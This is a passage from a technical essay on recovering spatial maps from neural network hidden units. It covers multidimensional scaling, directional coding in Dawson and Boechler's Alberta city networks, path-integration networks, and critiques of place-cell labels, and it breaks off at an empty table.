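The squared distances are 16, 20 and 4, plus the zeros on the diagonal. Every row and column averages 10, and so does the whole table, so double-centring turns each squared distance d² into 5 − d²/2:

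| B | West | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 5 | −3 | −5 | 3 |
| North | −3 | 5 | 3 | −5 |
| East | −5 | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| South | 3 | −5 | −3 | 5 |

The largest eigenvalue is 16, with eigenvector (−½, ½, ½, −½). The next is 4, with eigenvector (½, ½, −½, −½). The other two are 0, so a flat map fits the distances perfectly. Multiplying the eigenvectors by √16 = 4 and √4 = 2 gives

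West (−2, 1), North (2, 1), East (2, −1), South (−2, −1).

These points form a 4 × 2 rectangle with all the right distances. But North is no higher on the map than West, because the first axis follows the direction in which the points spread out most. Wickelmaier gets a similar result for four Danish cities, using distances he measured on a map. Copenhagen is near one end of the first axis and Aalborg is at the other, so the axis runs roughly from southeast to northwest.

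If two eigenvalues are equal, even this rule doesn't determine the axes. *Classical MDS* gives the example of a central point with four others around it, one in each compass direction. Two ways of doing the same calculation return maps at different angles, with identical distances. Classical MDS would recover the 3 × 3 grid from either network, but because the grid has the same symmetry, the angle of the result wouldn't indicate the angle at which the map lay across the hidden units.

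Classical MDS on straight-line distances between activation patterns gives the same map as PCA, except that it may be rotated or flipped. The orientation of PCA maps of hidden units, including those of transformers trained on routes, is therefore also arbitrary. Other versions of MDS adjust the points step by step to match the distances, or only their rank order, and can give different maps.

### Laying the map over the true one

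To compare a recovered map with the true one, the researcher first aligns their centres. The researcher then rotates the recovered map, reflects it if necessary, and rescales it because activations aren't measured in kilometres.

Suppose the true positions of the four towns, in kilometres from their centre, are

West (−11, −2), North (5, 10), East (11, 2), South (−5, −10).

Rotating the MDS map anticlockwise by about 37 degrees and enlarging it by a factor of five sends each point (x, y) to (4x − 3y, 3x + 4y). West moves from (−2, 1) to (−11, −2), exactly where it should be, and the other three towns also match. The calculation could just as validly have returned the second eigenvector with its signs reversed, and the researcher would then have had to flip the map first.

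Real maps rarely match perfectly, so the usual approach is to find the best compromise. Let P hold the true coordinates and X the recovered ones, both centred. The task is to find the scale s and the rotation or reflection R that minimise

‖P − sXR‖².

The singular value decomposition factorises XᵀP as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ is diagonal. The best R is then UVᵀ, and the best s is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ divided by ‖X‖². For the four towns, s = 100/20 = 5.

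The alignment has little freedom to create a match. On a flat map, it can adjust only four numbers (two for the shift, one for the angle and one for the scale) and choose whether to flip the map, while 25 grid nodes have 50 coordinates. By comparison, a linear probe on 20 hidden units has 40 weights to adjust. The scale must be the same in every direction, because separate stretching along two axes could turn the 4 × 2 rectangle into a square and hide a real distortion.

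### What a good fit leaves open

MDS will produce a map even from a table with no layout in it, such as the table of equal distances that Groenen and van de Velden (2004) consider in *Multidimensional Scaling*. A version of MDS that minimises the mismatch in distances arranges the points in concentric circles, and swapping their labels makes the fit no worse. The inputs to the grid network are also equally far apart, with a distance of √2 between every pair. For a 5 × 5 grid, classical MDS would find 24 equal eigenvalues, and the best two dimensions would account for only a twelfth of their total, compared with all of it in the four-town example.

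A good overall fit can also hide local errors. Of the 300 pairs of nodes in a 5 × 5 grid, only 40 are neighbours, so the correlation between distances depends mostly on the other 260. A small fold in one corner of the layout may hardly change that correlation.

Nodes that appear together in training are also close together on the grid, so an accurate map can't show which of the two the hidden units reflect. Ghiselli-Crippa and Munro separated them in a later experiment. They trained some networks to output each node's coordinates as well as its neighbours, and shuffled the coordinates among the nodes while keeping the neighbour pairs the same. Distances between the nodes' hidden representations then followed the original layout, from which the neighbour pairs came, much more closely than the shuffled coordinates. Coordinates that agreed with the neighbour pairs improved the map.

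Finally, the fit doesn't show that the network needs the whole layout. In the N-2-H-N networks, all information about a node passes through two units, so the outputs depend on its position there. Replacing one node's activations with a neighbour's would produce the neighbour's list, but this would also happen in a network with a folded map, which still names the neighbours correctly. Naming neighbours requires the right nodes to be distinguishable. The network would use the long-range arrangement if it had to give the distance between any two places.

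## Networks that judge distances and bearings between cities in Alberta

Michael Dawson and his colleagues at the University of Alberta trained networks to judge distances and bearings between cities in Alberta. *Representing an Intrinsically Nonmetric Space of Compass Directions in an Artificial Neural Network* (Dawson and Boechler, 2007) describes a network trained to judge the bearings among 13 cities. Dawson and Boechler interpreted the network's internal structure and report that it had developed "a coarse directional code".

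Dawson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists two earlier papers that also cover distance. Dawson, Boechler and Valsangkar-Smyth (2000) argue in *Representing Space in a PDP Network* that coarse allocentric coding can support both metric and nonmetric spatial judgements. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, is an older name for neural network models of this kind.) Dawson, Boechler and Orsten (2005) describe a network that uses coarse allocentric coding of direction to represent distances between locations. LibreTexts cites both papers for the claim that pooling broadly tuned units can give high accuracy.

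*Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation* (Wolbers and Wiener, 2014) defines an *allocentric* code as one that uses a frame of reference independent of the observer. An *egocentric* code is relative to the observer. "Calgary is south of Edmonton" is allocentric, and "Calgary is straight ahead" is egocentric. If a network's input only names two cities, there is no observer, so "allocentric" describes the task as much as anything the network learned. The more surprising part of the 2005 claim is that a code for direction can represent distance.

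### Why distances are symmetric and bearings aren't

The distance from Edmonton to Calgary equals the distance from Calgary to Edmonton. The bearing, the compass direction from one city to the other, turns by 180 degrees when the cities swap places. Dawson and Boechler call such judgements *antisymmetric*. They describe bearings as nonmetric because a metric, in the mathematical sense, has to give the same value in both directions. ("Nonmetric" MDS is unrelated. It uses only the rank order of the distances.)

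Thirteen cities form 78 pairs, so there are 78 distances and 156 bearings, because each pair has a bearing and its reverse. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) requires one number for each pair, so it can be used directly on a table of distances but not on a table of bearings. In *Mind, Body, World*, Dawson (2013) applies MDS to a table of distances between Alberta cities.

Bearings between cities determine the whole layout except its size. The bearings among three cities give the angles of the triangle they form, and more cities can be placed by triangulation. Distances fix the size but leave the map free to rotate or flip. On a flat map, 13 cities have 26 coordinates. Distances leave three of these undetermined (two for the map's position and one for its angle), as do bearings (two for position and one for size). In both cases, 23 numbers determine every answer in the table.

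A network can give nonmetric answers from an ordinary metric map by subtracting one city's coordinates from the other's. So even though bearings reverse when the cities are swapped, the hidden units may still hold a map. Researchers have to look at the weights or activations to find out what the units hold.

### Reading one hidden unit's weights

A hidden unit's weights are easiest to interpret when the network has one input unit per city. If only Edmonton's input is on, the hidden unit receives the weight from that input, so its 13 weights show how each city affects it. A researcher can write these weights on a map of Alberta and look for a pattern.

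There are two natural patterns to try. The unit may have a preferred position c, with weights that rise or fall with each city's distance from it:

wᵢ ≈ a + b‖pᵢ − c‖

Here wᵢ is the weight from city i, pᵢ is the city's position, and a and b are numbers to fit. Alternatively, the unit may have a preferred direction, with weights that rise steadily across the map in that direction:

wᵢ ≈ a + v·pᵢ

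The arrow v points in the preferred direction, and its length is the rate at which the weights rise. An ordinary regression of the weights on the cities' east and north coordinates gives v.

In this invented example, the positions of six towns are measured in hundreds of kilometres from the centre of the group, and the fourth column lists the weights of one hidden unit.

| Town | East | North | Weight | Weight predicted from direction |
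|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | −2 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Birch | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cedar | −1 | −2 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Dogwood | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Elm | 0 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Fir | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The best fit has a = 0 and v = (0.3, 0.4), which points about 37 degrees east of north. The squared errors add up to 0.10 and the squared weights to 4.20, so R² = 1 − 0.10/4.20, or about 0.98. Predicting each town's weight from a fit to the other five lowers R² to about 0.92.

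The researcher would repeat this for every hidden unit, comparing how well a preferred position and a preferred direction fit. The comparison is slightly biased toward position, because the position formula has an extra number to adjust and can match the direction formula as closely as one likes. If the preferred position lies very far outside the map, the distance to it changes almost steadily across the map, just as a directional pattern does. A slightly better fit is therefore no reason to prefer position, particularly if the best position is far away.

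### From two directions to a distance

A good fit for each unit doesn't show that the units together can produce the judgements. For bearings, the input must also indicate which city is the starting point. If both cities share the same 13 inputs, "from Edmonton to Calgary" and "from Calgary to Edmonton" turn on the same two inputs, so the network must give the same answer to both. One solution is two sets of inputs, one for the origin and one for the destination.

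Suppose the invented unit has the weights in the table for destinations and the same weights with their signs reversed for origins. For a journey from Ash to Birch, it receives 1.0 − (−0.3) = 1.3. For the return journey, it receives −1.3. A second unit, with v = (0.4, −0.3) at right angles to the first, fits its direction exactly. It receives 1.6 for the outward journey and −1.6 for the return.

Each weighted sum measures how far the journey goes in one direction. Both arrows have length 0.5, so the squared distance is four times the sum of the squared signals:

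d = 2√(1.3² + 1.6²) ≈ 4.12

The units give a distance of about 412 kilometres, compared with a true distance of 400. Reversing the signs of the signals leaves their squares unchanged, so the estimate is the same for the return journey. Combining the arrows in proportion to the same two signed signals gives the bearing, which is about 88 degrees on the way out, compared with a true bearing of 90, and 268 degrees on the way back.

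More units can share the work. Suppose K units, with K at least 3, have preferred directions φₖ spaced evenly around the compass, all with arrows of length 1. For a journey of distance d on bearing θ, unit k receives

sₖ = d cos(θ − φₖ)

and the squares add up to

Σsₖ² = Kd²/2.

This total doesn't depend on the bearing θ, so a population of directional units can encode distance. A single unit can't, because a small signal could come from a short journey or from a long one at right angles to the unit's preferred direction.

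The code is coarse because each unit responds to a wide range of directions. If a unit is on whenever its signal is positive, it is on for half the compass. Each range has two edges, so five units with evenly spaced preferred directions divide the compass into ten sectors of 36 degrees. Five units in a local code would give five sectors of 72 degrees. As on a line, the number of edges does not depend on the width of the ranges.

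However, the half-compass width suits reversal. Suppose the five units prefer 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. A journey due north turns on the first, second and fifth, and a journey due south turns on the third and fourth. Reversing a journey turns every active unit off and every inactive unit on, unless the bearing falls exactly on the edge of a unit's range, so the relation between a bearing and its reverse is the same for all pairs of cities. This is one way to understand Dawson and Boechler's conclusion that a coarse directional code has the advantage of representing antisymmetric regularities. A local code could store the same answers, but it would have to store each pair of opposite directions as a separate fact about two unrelated units.

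On/off units of this kind do not encode distance, because a short journey north and a long one produce the same pattern. Recovering the distance requires graded activations.

### The same weights can mean different things

Which journeys activate a unit depends on both its weights and how it turns its weighted sum into an activation. Many networks use an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 as the sum increases. Dawson's laboratory has also studied *value units*, whose activation rises to a peak and then falls. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (Piercey and Dawson, 1999) links these units to coarse coding. In *Mind, Body, World*, Dawson notes that a hidden value unit's trigger features are the input patterns at right angles to its weights, so that the weighted sum is zero.

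The next table gives the invented unit's activation for four journeys, using each kind of function. The S-shaped function is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the weighted sum, and the peaked one is e^(−s²), a simple stand-in for a value unit.

| Journey | Weighted sum | S-shaped | Peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash to Birch (east) | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Birch to Ash (west) | −1.3 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Ash to Dogwood (southeast) | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
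| Dogwood to Ash (northwest) | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The weights increase towards the northeast in both cases. With the S-shaped function, the unit responds most to long journeys in roughly that direction, as its weights suggest. With the peaked function, it responds most to very short journeys and to journeys at right angles to that direction, so a researcher who read "northeast" off the weights would be wrong by 90 degrees.

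Reversing a journey also affects the two kinds of unit differently. The S-shaped activations for a journey and its return add up to 1, so an output unit can distinguish them. The peaked activations are equal if the peak is at zero, so a network that judges bearings would need some units with a different peak, or some other way to distinguish the two journeys. For distance, this equality is useful. Near the peak, 1 − e^(−s²) is approximately s², so the drop in activation supplies the squares that the distance formula requires, and an output unit only has to add them up.

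The input coding matters just as much. A network that judges only distance can use a single set of city inputs, because the order of the cities is irrelevant. Each hidden unit then receives wᵢ + wⱼ, the sum of the two cities' weights. If the weights are purely directional, this sum depends on pᵢ + pⱼ, the sum of the cities' positions, which gives their midpoint but not the distance between them. Two towns 400 kilometres apart would produce the same signals as two towns 40 kilometres apart with the same midpoint. Weights based on a city's distance from a preferred position avoid this problem, because the two cities' combined distance from that position changes as they move apart around a fixed midpoint.

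So the same directional weights could support distance judgements with one input coding and fail with another. (They might not fail on the training examples. If all 78 pairs have different midpoints, a network could learn which distance goes with each midpoint without any general rule.)

### How easily would random weights fit a map?

The researcher knows the map of Alberta before looking at the weights and can try many positions and directions until one fits. With only 13 cities, some fits will look good by chance.

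For the directional pattern, the size of this problem is easy to calculate. If a unit's weights are independent random draws from a bell curve, the chance that the best direction reaches an R² of at least r is

(1 − r)^((n−3)/2),

where n is the number of cities. With 13 cities the exponent is 5, and one random unit in 20 reaches an R² of 0.45 or more, a correlation of about 0.67 between actual and predicted weights. With six towns, one in 20 reaches 0.86. The invented unit's 0.98 is still unusual, because only about one random unit in 270 would match it.

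If a network has ten random hidden units, the chance that at least one passes the 0.45 mark is about 40%. A single well-fitting unit is therefore weak evidence. A good fit in most of the units is much stronger evidence, so a study should report every unit's score. Preferred positions need a stricter standard because they give the researcher an extra number to adjust.

A shuffling test sets this standard without assuming a bell curve. The researcher randomly reassigns a unit's 13 weights to the cities, repeats the whole search for the best position or direction, and records the score. After a thousand shuffles, the real score should be well above nearly all the shuffled scores.

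Passing this test shows only that the weights are related to geography. Two neighbouring cities have similar distances and bearings to most other places, so a network can often handle them in similar ways. Many smooth patterns of weights would correlate with some direction across Alberta, including patterns that peak in the middle of the province or follow a curve. To support a directional code in particular, a researcher should leave out some cities, fit the competing patterns to the rest, and see which best predicts the weights for the omitted cities.

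### Looking for the layout without the map

A researcher can also test for directional coding without using the cities' coordinates. If the network has separate inputs for origins and destinations, each hidden unit's two sets of weights should be negatives of each other, apart from a constant, so a city with a high weight as a destination should have a low one as an origin. Random weights wouldn't produce this pattern, and the researcher can't create it by adjusting a map.

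The weights of all the units together should also have a simple structure. Put the destination weights in a table with a row for each city and a column for each hidden unit, and subtract the average of each column. If every unit is directional, the table equals

W = PVᵀ,

where P holds the cities' centred coordinates and V has a row for each unit's arrow. However many hidden units there are, PCA on the cities' rows should find only two components with any substantial variance. Plotting these two components gives a map of the cities. Units with preferred positions inside the map would generally need more components, because distance from a point doesn't change steadily across the map.

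This map may be distorted. The squared distance between two cities' rows in W is

Σ(vₖ·Δ)²,

where Δ is the difference between their positions. The two arrows in the invented example, (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.3), are equally long and at right angles, so this equals 0.25 times the squared distance on the ground and the map has the right proportions. If the second arrow were (0.4, 0.3), the two units would prefer nearly the same direction. Distances from southwest to northeast would then come out seven times as long as equal distances from southeast to northwest. The layout would still be recoverable, but only by stretching the map as well as rotating it.

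The network's later weights may undo such a stretch, so a distorted map in the weights doesn't imply distorted judgements. But because of the stretch, a simple comparison of distances could make a directional code look worse than it is.

### Does the network use the code?

A network could answer all the training pairs correctly by memorizing them. A better test is to leave some pairs out of training, while keeping every city in at least some of the others. The layout has only 23 free numbers, so 68 of the 78 distances should usually be enough to determine the other ten. If the network gets the missing distances right, its answers have at least some of the regularity of a map.

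For bearings, leaving one direction of a pair out of training tests whether the network's code represents antisymmetry in a general way. If it does, a network that has learned the bearing from Edmonton to Calgary should give the reverse bearing correctly without having seen it. Leaving out both directions would test whether the network can work out the bearing from the rest of the layout.

Another comparison is to train the same kind of network on the same 78 distances, randomly reassigned to pairs of cities. The shuffled distances almost certainly fit no flat layout well, so any network that learns them must do so in some other way. Its hidden units show how often spatial-looking weights appear without a real layout to learn. Swapping the names of the cities would be useless as a control, because with one input per city the names are arbitrary and the network would learn the same map with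 different labels.

The most direct check is to replace each hidden unit's weights with the ones its preferred position or direction predicts, then run the network again. In the invented example, this changes the first unit's signal for Ash to Birch from 1.3 to 1.2, and the estimated distance from 412 to exactly 400 kilometres. If a trained network's judgements remained accurate after the replacement, the simple code would be sufficient. If they became much worse, the differences between the actual and predicted weights would be contributing to the network's accuracy, even with an R² of 0.98. Removing whole hidden units is a cruder test because it shows that a unit matters, but not which part of its weights does.

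Dawson and Boechler's abstract describes the directional code and its advantage for antisymmetric judgements, but gives no fit score, shuffled comparison, or result for pairs of cities the network was not trained on. The abstract is good evidence that the researchers found a directional interpretation of one trained network, but tests like these are needed to show how much of the network's behaviour that interpretation explains.

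Weights are also unusually accessible in a network like this because it has one input per city and a single hidden layer, so every city has its own weight into every hidden unit. A language model receives a place name as one or more pieces of text, some of which also occur in other words, and combines them with the surrounding text over many layers. A neuron deep in the model therefore has no single weight for Edmonton. Researchers can still record the neuron's activation when the name appears and fit a position or direction to it, but the result then depends on the sentences they use as well as the cities.

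## Simulated navigators: units that look spatial and populations that carry position

The Alberta networks evaluate relations between fixed places, while a simulated navigator must track its own position as it moves, usually from its speed and direction or from camera images.

Researchers often compare the hidden units of these networks with cells in two connected parts of the brain, the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex. *Place cells* are active when an animal is in one particular area. *Grid cells* are active at many places that form a regular lattice. *Border cells* are active along a wall, and *head-direction cells* are active when the animal faces a particular way. The names describe response maps, which don't show whether a network needs such units to track position.

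### Networks trained to report where they are

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units to do *path integration*, which means working out position by adding up movements. At each time step, the network receives a simulated animal's speed and direction, and two output units have to give the animal's x and y coordinates. The animal starts at the centre of a square, triangular or hexagonal arena and moves for 500 steps.

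The network is *recurrent*: its hidden units feed back into one another, so their activity can carry information from one step to the next. Unit i has an internal state xᵢ that changes as

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼuⱼ + (input from speed and direction) + bᵢ + ξᵢ.

Here uⱼ = tanh(xⱼ) is the activation of unit j, Wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit i, bᵢ is a learned constant and ξᵢ is random noise. A time step lasts a tenth of τ, so at each step a unit keeps nine tenths of its old state and adds a tenth of what it receives.

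The two outputs are weighted sums of the 100 activations, so they act as a linear probe that is trained along with the rest of the network. It would therefore be unsurprising to find that position can be decoded from these hidden units. Training does not require the individual units to respond to anything in particular.

Cueva and Wei sorted the units by looking at their response maps. Some had several fields on a regular lattice, some were active in bands that usually ran parallel to a wall, and many responded to part of the boundary. Most of the rest had stable but irregular fields. The units most strongly tuned to direction had no clear spatial pattern.

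In Cueva and Wei's networks, the grid-like units appeared only when the hidden units were noisy and the speed input was zero for much of the time (90% of it, for example), which forced the network to hold a position in memory. Training also had to penalize the units' squared activations, a stand-in for the energy that neural activity uses. The lattice was rectangular in square arenas and closer to triangular in the other two, whereas grid cells in rats often form a triangular lattice even in a square enclosure.

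The grid-like units also lacked the variety of spacings that grid cells have in the brain, which limits how well they could locate the animal by themselves. If several units share a spacing and orientation, moving the animal by one full period leaves all their activations unchanged. Only the activations of other units can then differ between the two places, and those units may well include the irregular, unnamed ones.

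Cueva and Wei suspect that the boundary-related activity of the border units lets the network correct its errors when the animal meets a wall. The network's squared error grew steadily while the animal stayed away from the walls and fell when it met one, although the input indicated a wall only through a change in how the animal moved. These corrections kept the error stable on runs at least 10,000 times longer than those in training. The experiment varied contact with the walls, not the activity of the border units, so it shows that the network uses the walls to correct its errors, but not which units make the corrections possible.

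### Accurate navigation without grid-like units

The networks in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* also learned to report position, but the paper describes no grid-like units. They have 256 hidden units that can each hold a value over many time steps. The simulated rat receives noisy estimates of its own motion and, when it touches a wall, its distance and angle to that wall. It isn't told which wall it touched.

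When the rat starts from an unknown point in a familiar arena, the network's error drops sharply over about five wall contacts. It ends up level with that of a near-ideal statistical method that tracks 1,000 guesses about the rat's position and has an exact map of the arena.

In a version of the task with 100 possible arenas, the networks' less spatially selective units had stronger connections to the outputs that identify the arena. This finding doesn't extend to the two outputs for the rat's position, so it doesn't show that place-like units matter less in general. A unit with one activation throughout arena 12 and another throughout arena 57 is very useful for telling the two arenas apart, even though it doesn't help locate the rat within either.

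The hidden units also held information that even a good map of position would not show. A linear regression on their activations could predict how uncertain the statistical method was about the rat's location, including the direction of greatest uncertainty. In another version, the network learned to find its way in arenas it had never encountered. Its hidden layer was then frozen, and new output weights were trained to identify which of 100 arenas the rat was in. By late in a run, they were correct about 85% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

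Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, found no grid-like units either. Their network tracks position in six environments from its velocity and a constant signal that identifies the environment. A recurrent layer feeds 100 output units. The most active recurrent units respond along walls, while the most active output units each respond in one compact area. (About half the output units are silent in the square arena.)

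It would be natural to conclude that tracking position leads a network to develop place-like units. But the decoder has a lot to do with it. Pettersen and colleagues give each output unit a centre μᵢ, the average of the positions visited, weighted by the unit's activation pᵢ. They then estimate the current position as the average of the centres, weighted by the current activations:

μᵢ = E[pᵢx] / E[pᵢ]  and  x̂ = Σpᵢμᵢ / Σpᵢ,

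where E is an average over the path. There are no decoder weights to train, so the output units have to adapt to the decoder.

An invented example in one dimension shows what this rewards. Suppose an animal visits all positions from 0 to 1 equally often, and two broad units have activations p₁ = x and p₂ = 1 − x. A linear readout can recover the position perfectly by copying the first unit. But the units' centres are at ⅔ and ⅓, so the fixed decoder gives

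x̂ = ⅔x + ⅓(1 − x) = (1 + x)/3.

The decoder estimates ⅓ when the animal is at 0 and ⅔ when it is at 1. Its average error is ⅙. Ten narrow units, each active in its own tenth of the line, would reduce the average error to 1/40. The decoder can output a position near a wall only if some units are active mostly near that wall.

The place-like output units therefore result partly from the decoder, which Pettersen and colleagues modelled on the localized activity of place cells. They acknowledge that allowing only one centre per unit may restrict what the network can learn. The model is better evidence that border-like units can provide sufficient input for place-like units, and that path integration doesn't require grid-like units.

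The model also shows that the appearance of single units may reveal little about the layout. In open arenas, the centres of the output units' fields tend to lie on a roughly hexagonal lattice, although no unit has a grid-like response map. The output layer has the most place-like units, which are easier to label, but a two-dimensional PCA plot would leave out much more of its activity than of the recurrent layer's. Within one environment, four principal components account for over 90% of the variance in the recurrent layer, while even 25 aren't enough to reach 70–90% in the output layer.

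Researchers still disagree about why other networks do develop grid-like units. Pettersen and colleagues list several constraints that have produced them in other models, including limits on the overall size of the activity pattern and a requirement that equal distances in space produce equal distances in activity. Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023), in *NeuroAI*, question whether grid cells are for path integration at all, and Dorrell and Whittington, in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review theories of what the cells are for. A grid-like unit in a trained network may therefore reflect a noise setting or an activity penalty as much as the task.

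### Position that nobody asked for

A network can also learn to encode position without being trained on coordinates. In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) sent an agent around a Minecraft landscape with a cave, a forest and a bridge over a river. They trained a network to predict the next image from a sequence of earlier ones. A second neural network then learned to estimate the agent's position from the first network's activations, with an average error of 5.04 lattice units on a 40 × 65 map.

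An image can reveal a lot about where the agent is, so some of this accuracy might have nothing to do with prediction. To check, Gornet and Thomson trained a similar network to reproduce single images. Eighty percent of the position estimates from its activations were within 13.1 lattice units, compared with 7.3 for the predictive network. They then used a circular corridor with two identical red rooms. The single-image network could not distinguish the rooms, because identical images produce identical activations. The predictive network, which also received the images leading up to each room, could tell them apart.

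The predictive network's 128 units resemble the overlapping circles on a plane. Gornet and Thomson counted a unit as active when its activation was above its own 90th percentile. Each unit was active in a broad area, and these overlapping areas together covered the map. They write in the main text that the *number* of active units differs in 87.6% of the lattice squares, but in a figure caption they write that the *combination* is unique for 87.6% of the environment. Only the caption can be right, because the number of active units can take just 129 values, far too few to distinguish nearly 2,300 squares, whereas 128 on/off units have 2¹²⁸ combinations.

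The reported average field size, 254.6 square lattice units or 9.8% of the map, also depends on how the fields were measured. Gornet and Thomson fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to each unit's active positions and took the area where the curve's density was at least 0.0005. Suppose a unit had no spatial preference and its active positions were scattered evenly over the map. The standard formula for such a curve would still give it a field of only about 520 square units, or a fifth of the map. The average field is about half that size, so the units do look localized, but less strikingly than a comparison of 9.8% with 100% would suggest.

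Reducing every activation to on or off lowered the information about the distance between two places only from 0.627 bits to 0.542. A linear decoder given the difference between two on/off patterns also estimated the direction from one place to the other with an average error of 30.6 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guessing.

### Fifty units in a maze

*Neuroevolution of a recurrent neural network for spatial and working memory* (Zou, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports the sharpest contrast between single units and the population. A small simulated robot on wheels had to collect four rewards in a branching maze, returning home after each one, with as few repeat visits as possible. Its 50 recurrent units received 91 sensor values from a camera, proximity sensors and an accelerometer, and controlled its two wheels.

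Zou and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm instead of training the network on examples. The algorithm scored 50 sets of weights on the task, recombined and altered the better ones to make the next generation, and repeated this for 200 generations. The score counted rewards, returns home and repeat visits, and the robot didn't have to report its position.

The response maps of the 50 units were noisy. Some units were active nearly everywhere, some were quiet and others oscillated, and Zou and colleagues saw little sign of place information in any of them. (This was a judgement from the maps. A decoder for each unit would have tested it properly.)

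To read all the units together, they divided the maze into 110 bins and averaged the 50 activations in each bin over 15 runs. They then took the average activity in a bin from a new run and found the closest of the 110 stored patterns. This matched the correct bin 58% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

Zou and colleagues report an average error of 3.1 bins, or 0.25 metres, but they define the error loosely. They use "Euclidean distance" for the difference between two activity patterns, then say that this distance is the prediction error in bins, even though a difference between activity patterns isn't a length. They probably mean that they use similarity of activity to select a bin, and that the error is the distance in the maze between that bin and the correct one. Their figure supports this reading, because its scale runs from zero at the correct bin to the diagonal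 of the whole maze.

They also don't make clear whether the 3.1-bin error is averaged over all the answers or only the wrong ones. If it covers all of them, the wrong 42% missed by an average of 3.1/0.42 ≈ 7.4 bins, or about 0.6 metres in a maze 1.6 metres wide. If it covers only the wrong ones, the average miss was still 3.1 bins, whereas a code with smooth, overlapping fields would mostly confuse neighbouring bins. So the robot's activity identifies many places but may not arrange them much like a map, perhaps because distant corridors produce similar sensor readings.

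Some of the position information may also come directly from the sensors, since the camera image changes from place to place. Zou and colleagues didn't try to decode position from the 91 sensor values, so we can't tell how much the evolved network added. They shuffled the values from one type of sensor at a time, which had no significant effect on performance. Shuffling the input, recurrent or output weights lowered the average score from 3.65 to between 2.8 and 3.0, but we can learn little about position from such general damage.

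When the robot was on its way back from the rewards in the maze, the decoder could not reliably identify from the network's activity which of two paths the robot had just taken. It was right 47% of the time on one side of the maze and 55% on the other. Yet the robot limited its repeat visits, so Zou and colleagues conclude that the network must have kept some record of where the robot had been, which their decoder didn't find.

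The table compares the five studies. The errors can't be ranked, because the environments, inputs and decoders all differ.

| Study | What training rewards | Decoder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | Correct coordinates | Linear readout, trained with the network | Accurate tracking, stable on very long runs |
| *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* | Correct coordinates, and in one version the correct arena | Linear readout of position, trained with the network | Error level with a near-ideal method in a familiar arena |
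| Pettersen and colleagues | Correct coordinates and low activity | Fixed average of the units' centres | Average error of about 0.15 in the simulation's units |
| Gornet and Thomson | Correct next image | Separate neural network | Average error of 5.04 on a 40 × 65 map |
| Zou and colleagues | Rewards collected without repeats | Closest stored pattern | Correct bin in 58% of cases |

### Position in networks that never learned to navigate

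The strongest challenge to labels such as "place cell" comes from object-recognition networks, which have nothing to do with navigation. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) placed a camera at each point of a 17 × 17 grid in a virtual laboratory and took 24 views from each point. They fed the images to several of these networks. Keeping the networks' own weights fixed, they fitted linear probes, with a penalty on large weights, to predict the camera's position, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall.

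Probes fitted to 30% of the locations did far better than guessing on the remaining locations, even in untrained networks with random weights. Many units, including some in untrained networks, met standard criteria for place, border or head-direction cells, and most of the units combined more than one kind of tuning.

A network with random weights still turns similar images into similar activations. When the camera moves slightly, the view and the activations usually change slightly too. Given enough hidden units, a probe can find a weighted sum of their activations that changes steadily across the room.

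The held-out test is also fairly easy. An interior grid point has eight neighbours, and the chance that a random 30% sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The probe mostly fills small gaps between known places, which is easier than predicting a whole corner of the room.

When a network has rich sensory input, its decoding score should therefore beat that of the same network with random weights, and preferably that of the raw inputs too, rather than just chance. The single-image network in Gornet and Thomson's study is a stricter control because it was trained on the same images. The result applies less directly to path integration, since an animal's position can't be decoded from its current speed and direction alone. An untrained recurrent network might still retain some information about recent movements, so the random-weight control is worth running there too.

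Luo and colleagues also tested whether decoding position depended on the units with spatial labels. They ranked the units by how well each met the criteria for a label, removed the highest-ranked ones and fitted a new probe to the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, even when they removed a large proportion, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest probe weights reduced accuracy more, but position could still be decoded.

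A coarse code should behave in much this way. With circles on a plane, precision is proportional to the number of circles, so removing a fifth of them at random reduces the 8 edge crossings per unit length in the earlier example to 6.4 and makes the typical error only a quarter larger. The removed units could therefore have carried plenty of information about position without being the only units that did.

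Luo and colleagues conclude much more broadly that the search for such cell types should be "relegated to history". The reviewers whose comments eLife published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* thought this went too far. One pointed out that the room's walls had distinctive visual features, which might make position unusually easy to read, and that place cells in rodents persist in the dark, where they should disappear if the explanation were purely visual. Another observed that place-like units without direction tuning, the ones most like place cells in the hippocampus, were a small minority. The same reviewer argued that it isn't surprising that a probe can extract position from many weakly tuned units.

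In their reply, the researchers describe the networks not as models of the brain but as null models, which show what to expect without any machinery for navigation. The networks are very useful in that role because they show that a place-like response map is weak evidence that a network was built or trained to represent space. But a null model counts against real place cells only if the cells do no better than the model on the same measures, and Luo and colleagues hadn't made that comparison.

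### Removing units from a decoder or from the network

The reviewers' most important objection is that the vision networks never navigate, so removing units from a probe can't show what navigation depends on. One reviewer suggested giving a network a navigation task and disabling its spatially tuned units during the task.

The difference matters even in a very small network. Suppose two hidden units, A and B, both have an activation equal to an animal's east coordinate, measured from the centre of the arena. The part of the network that steers receives a signal only from A, but a probe with a small penalty on its weights will give A and B about half the weight each.

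| Unit removed | Its response map | Estimate from the old probe | Estimate from a refitted probe | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
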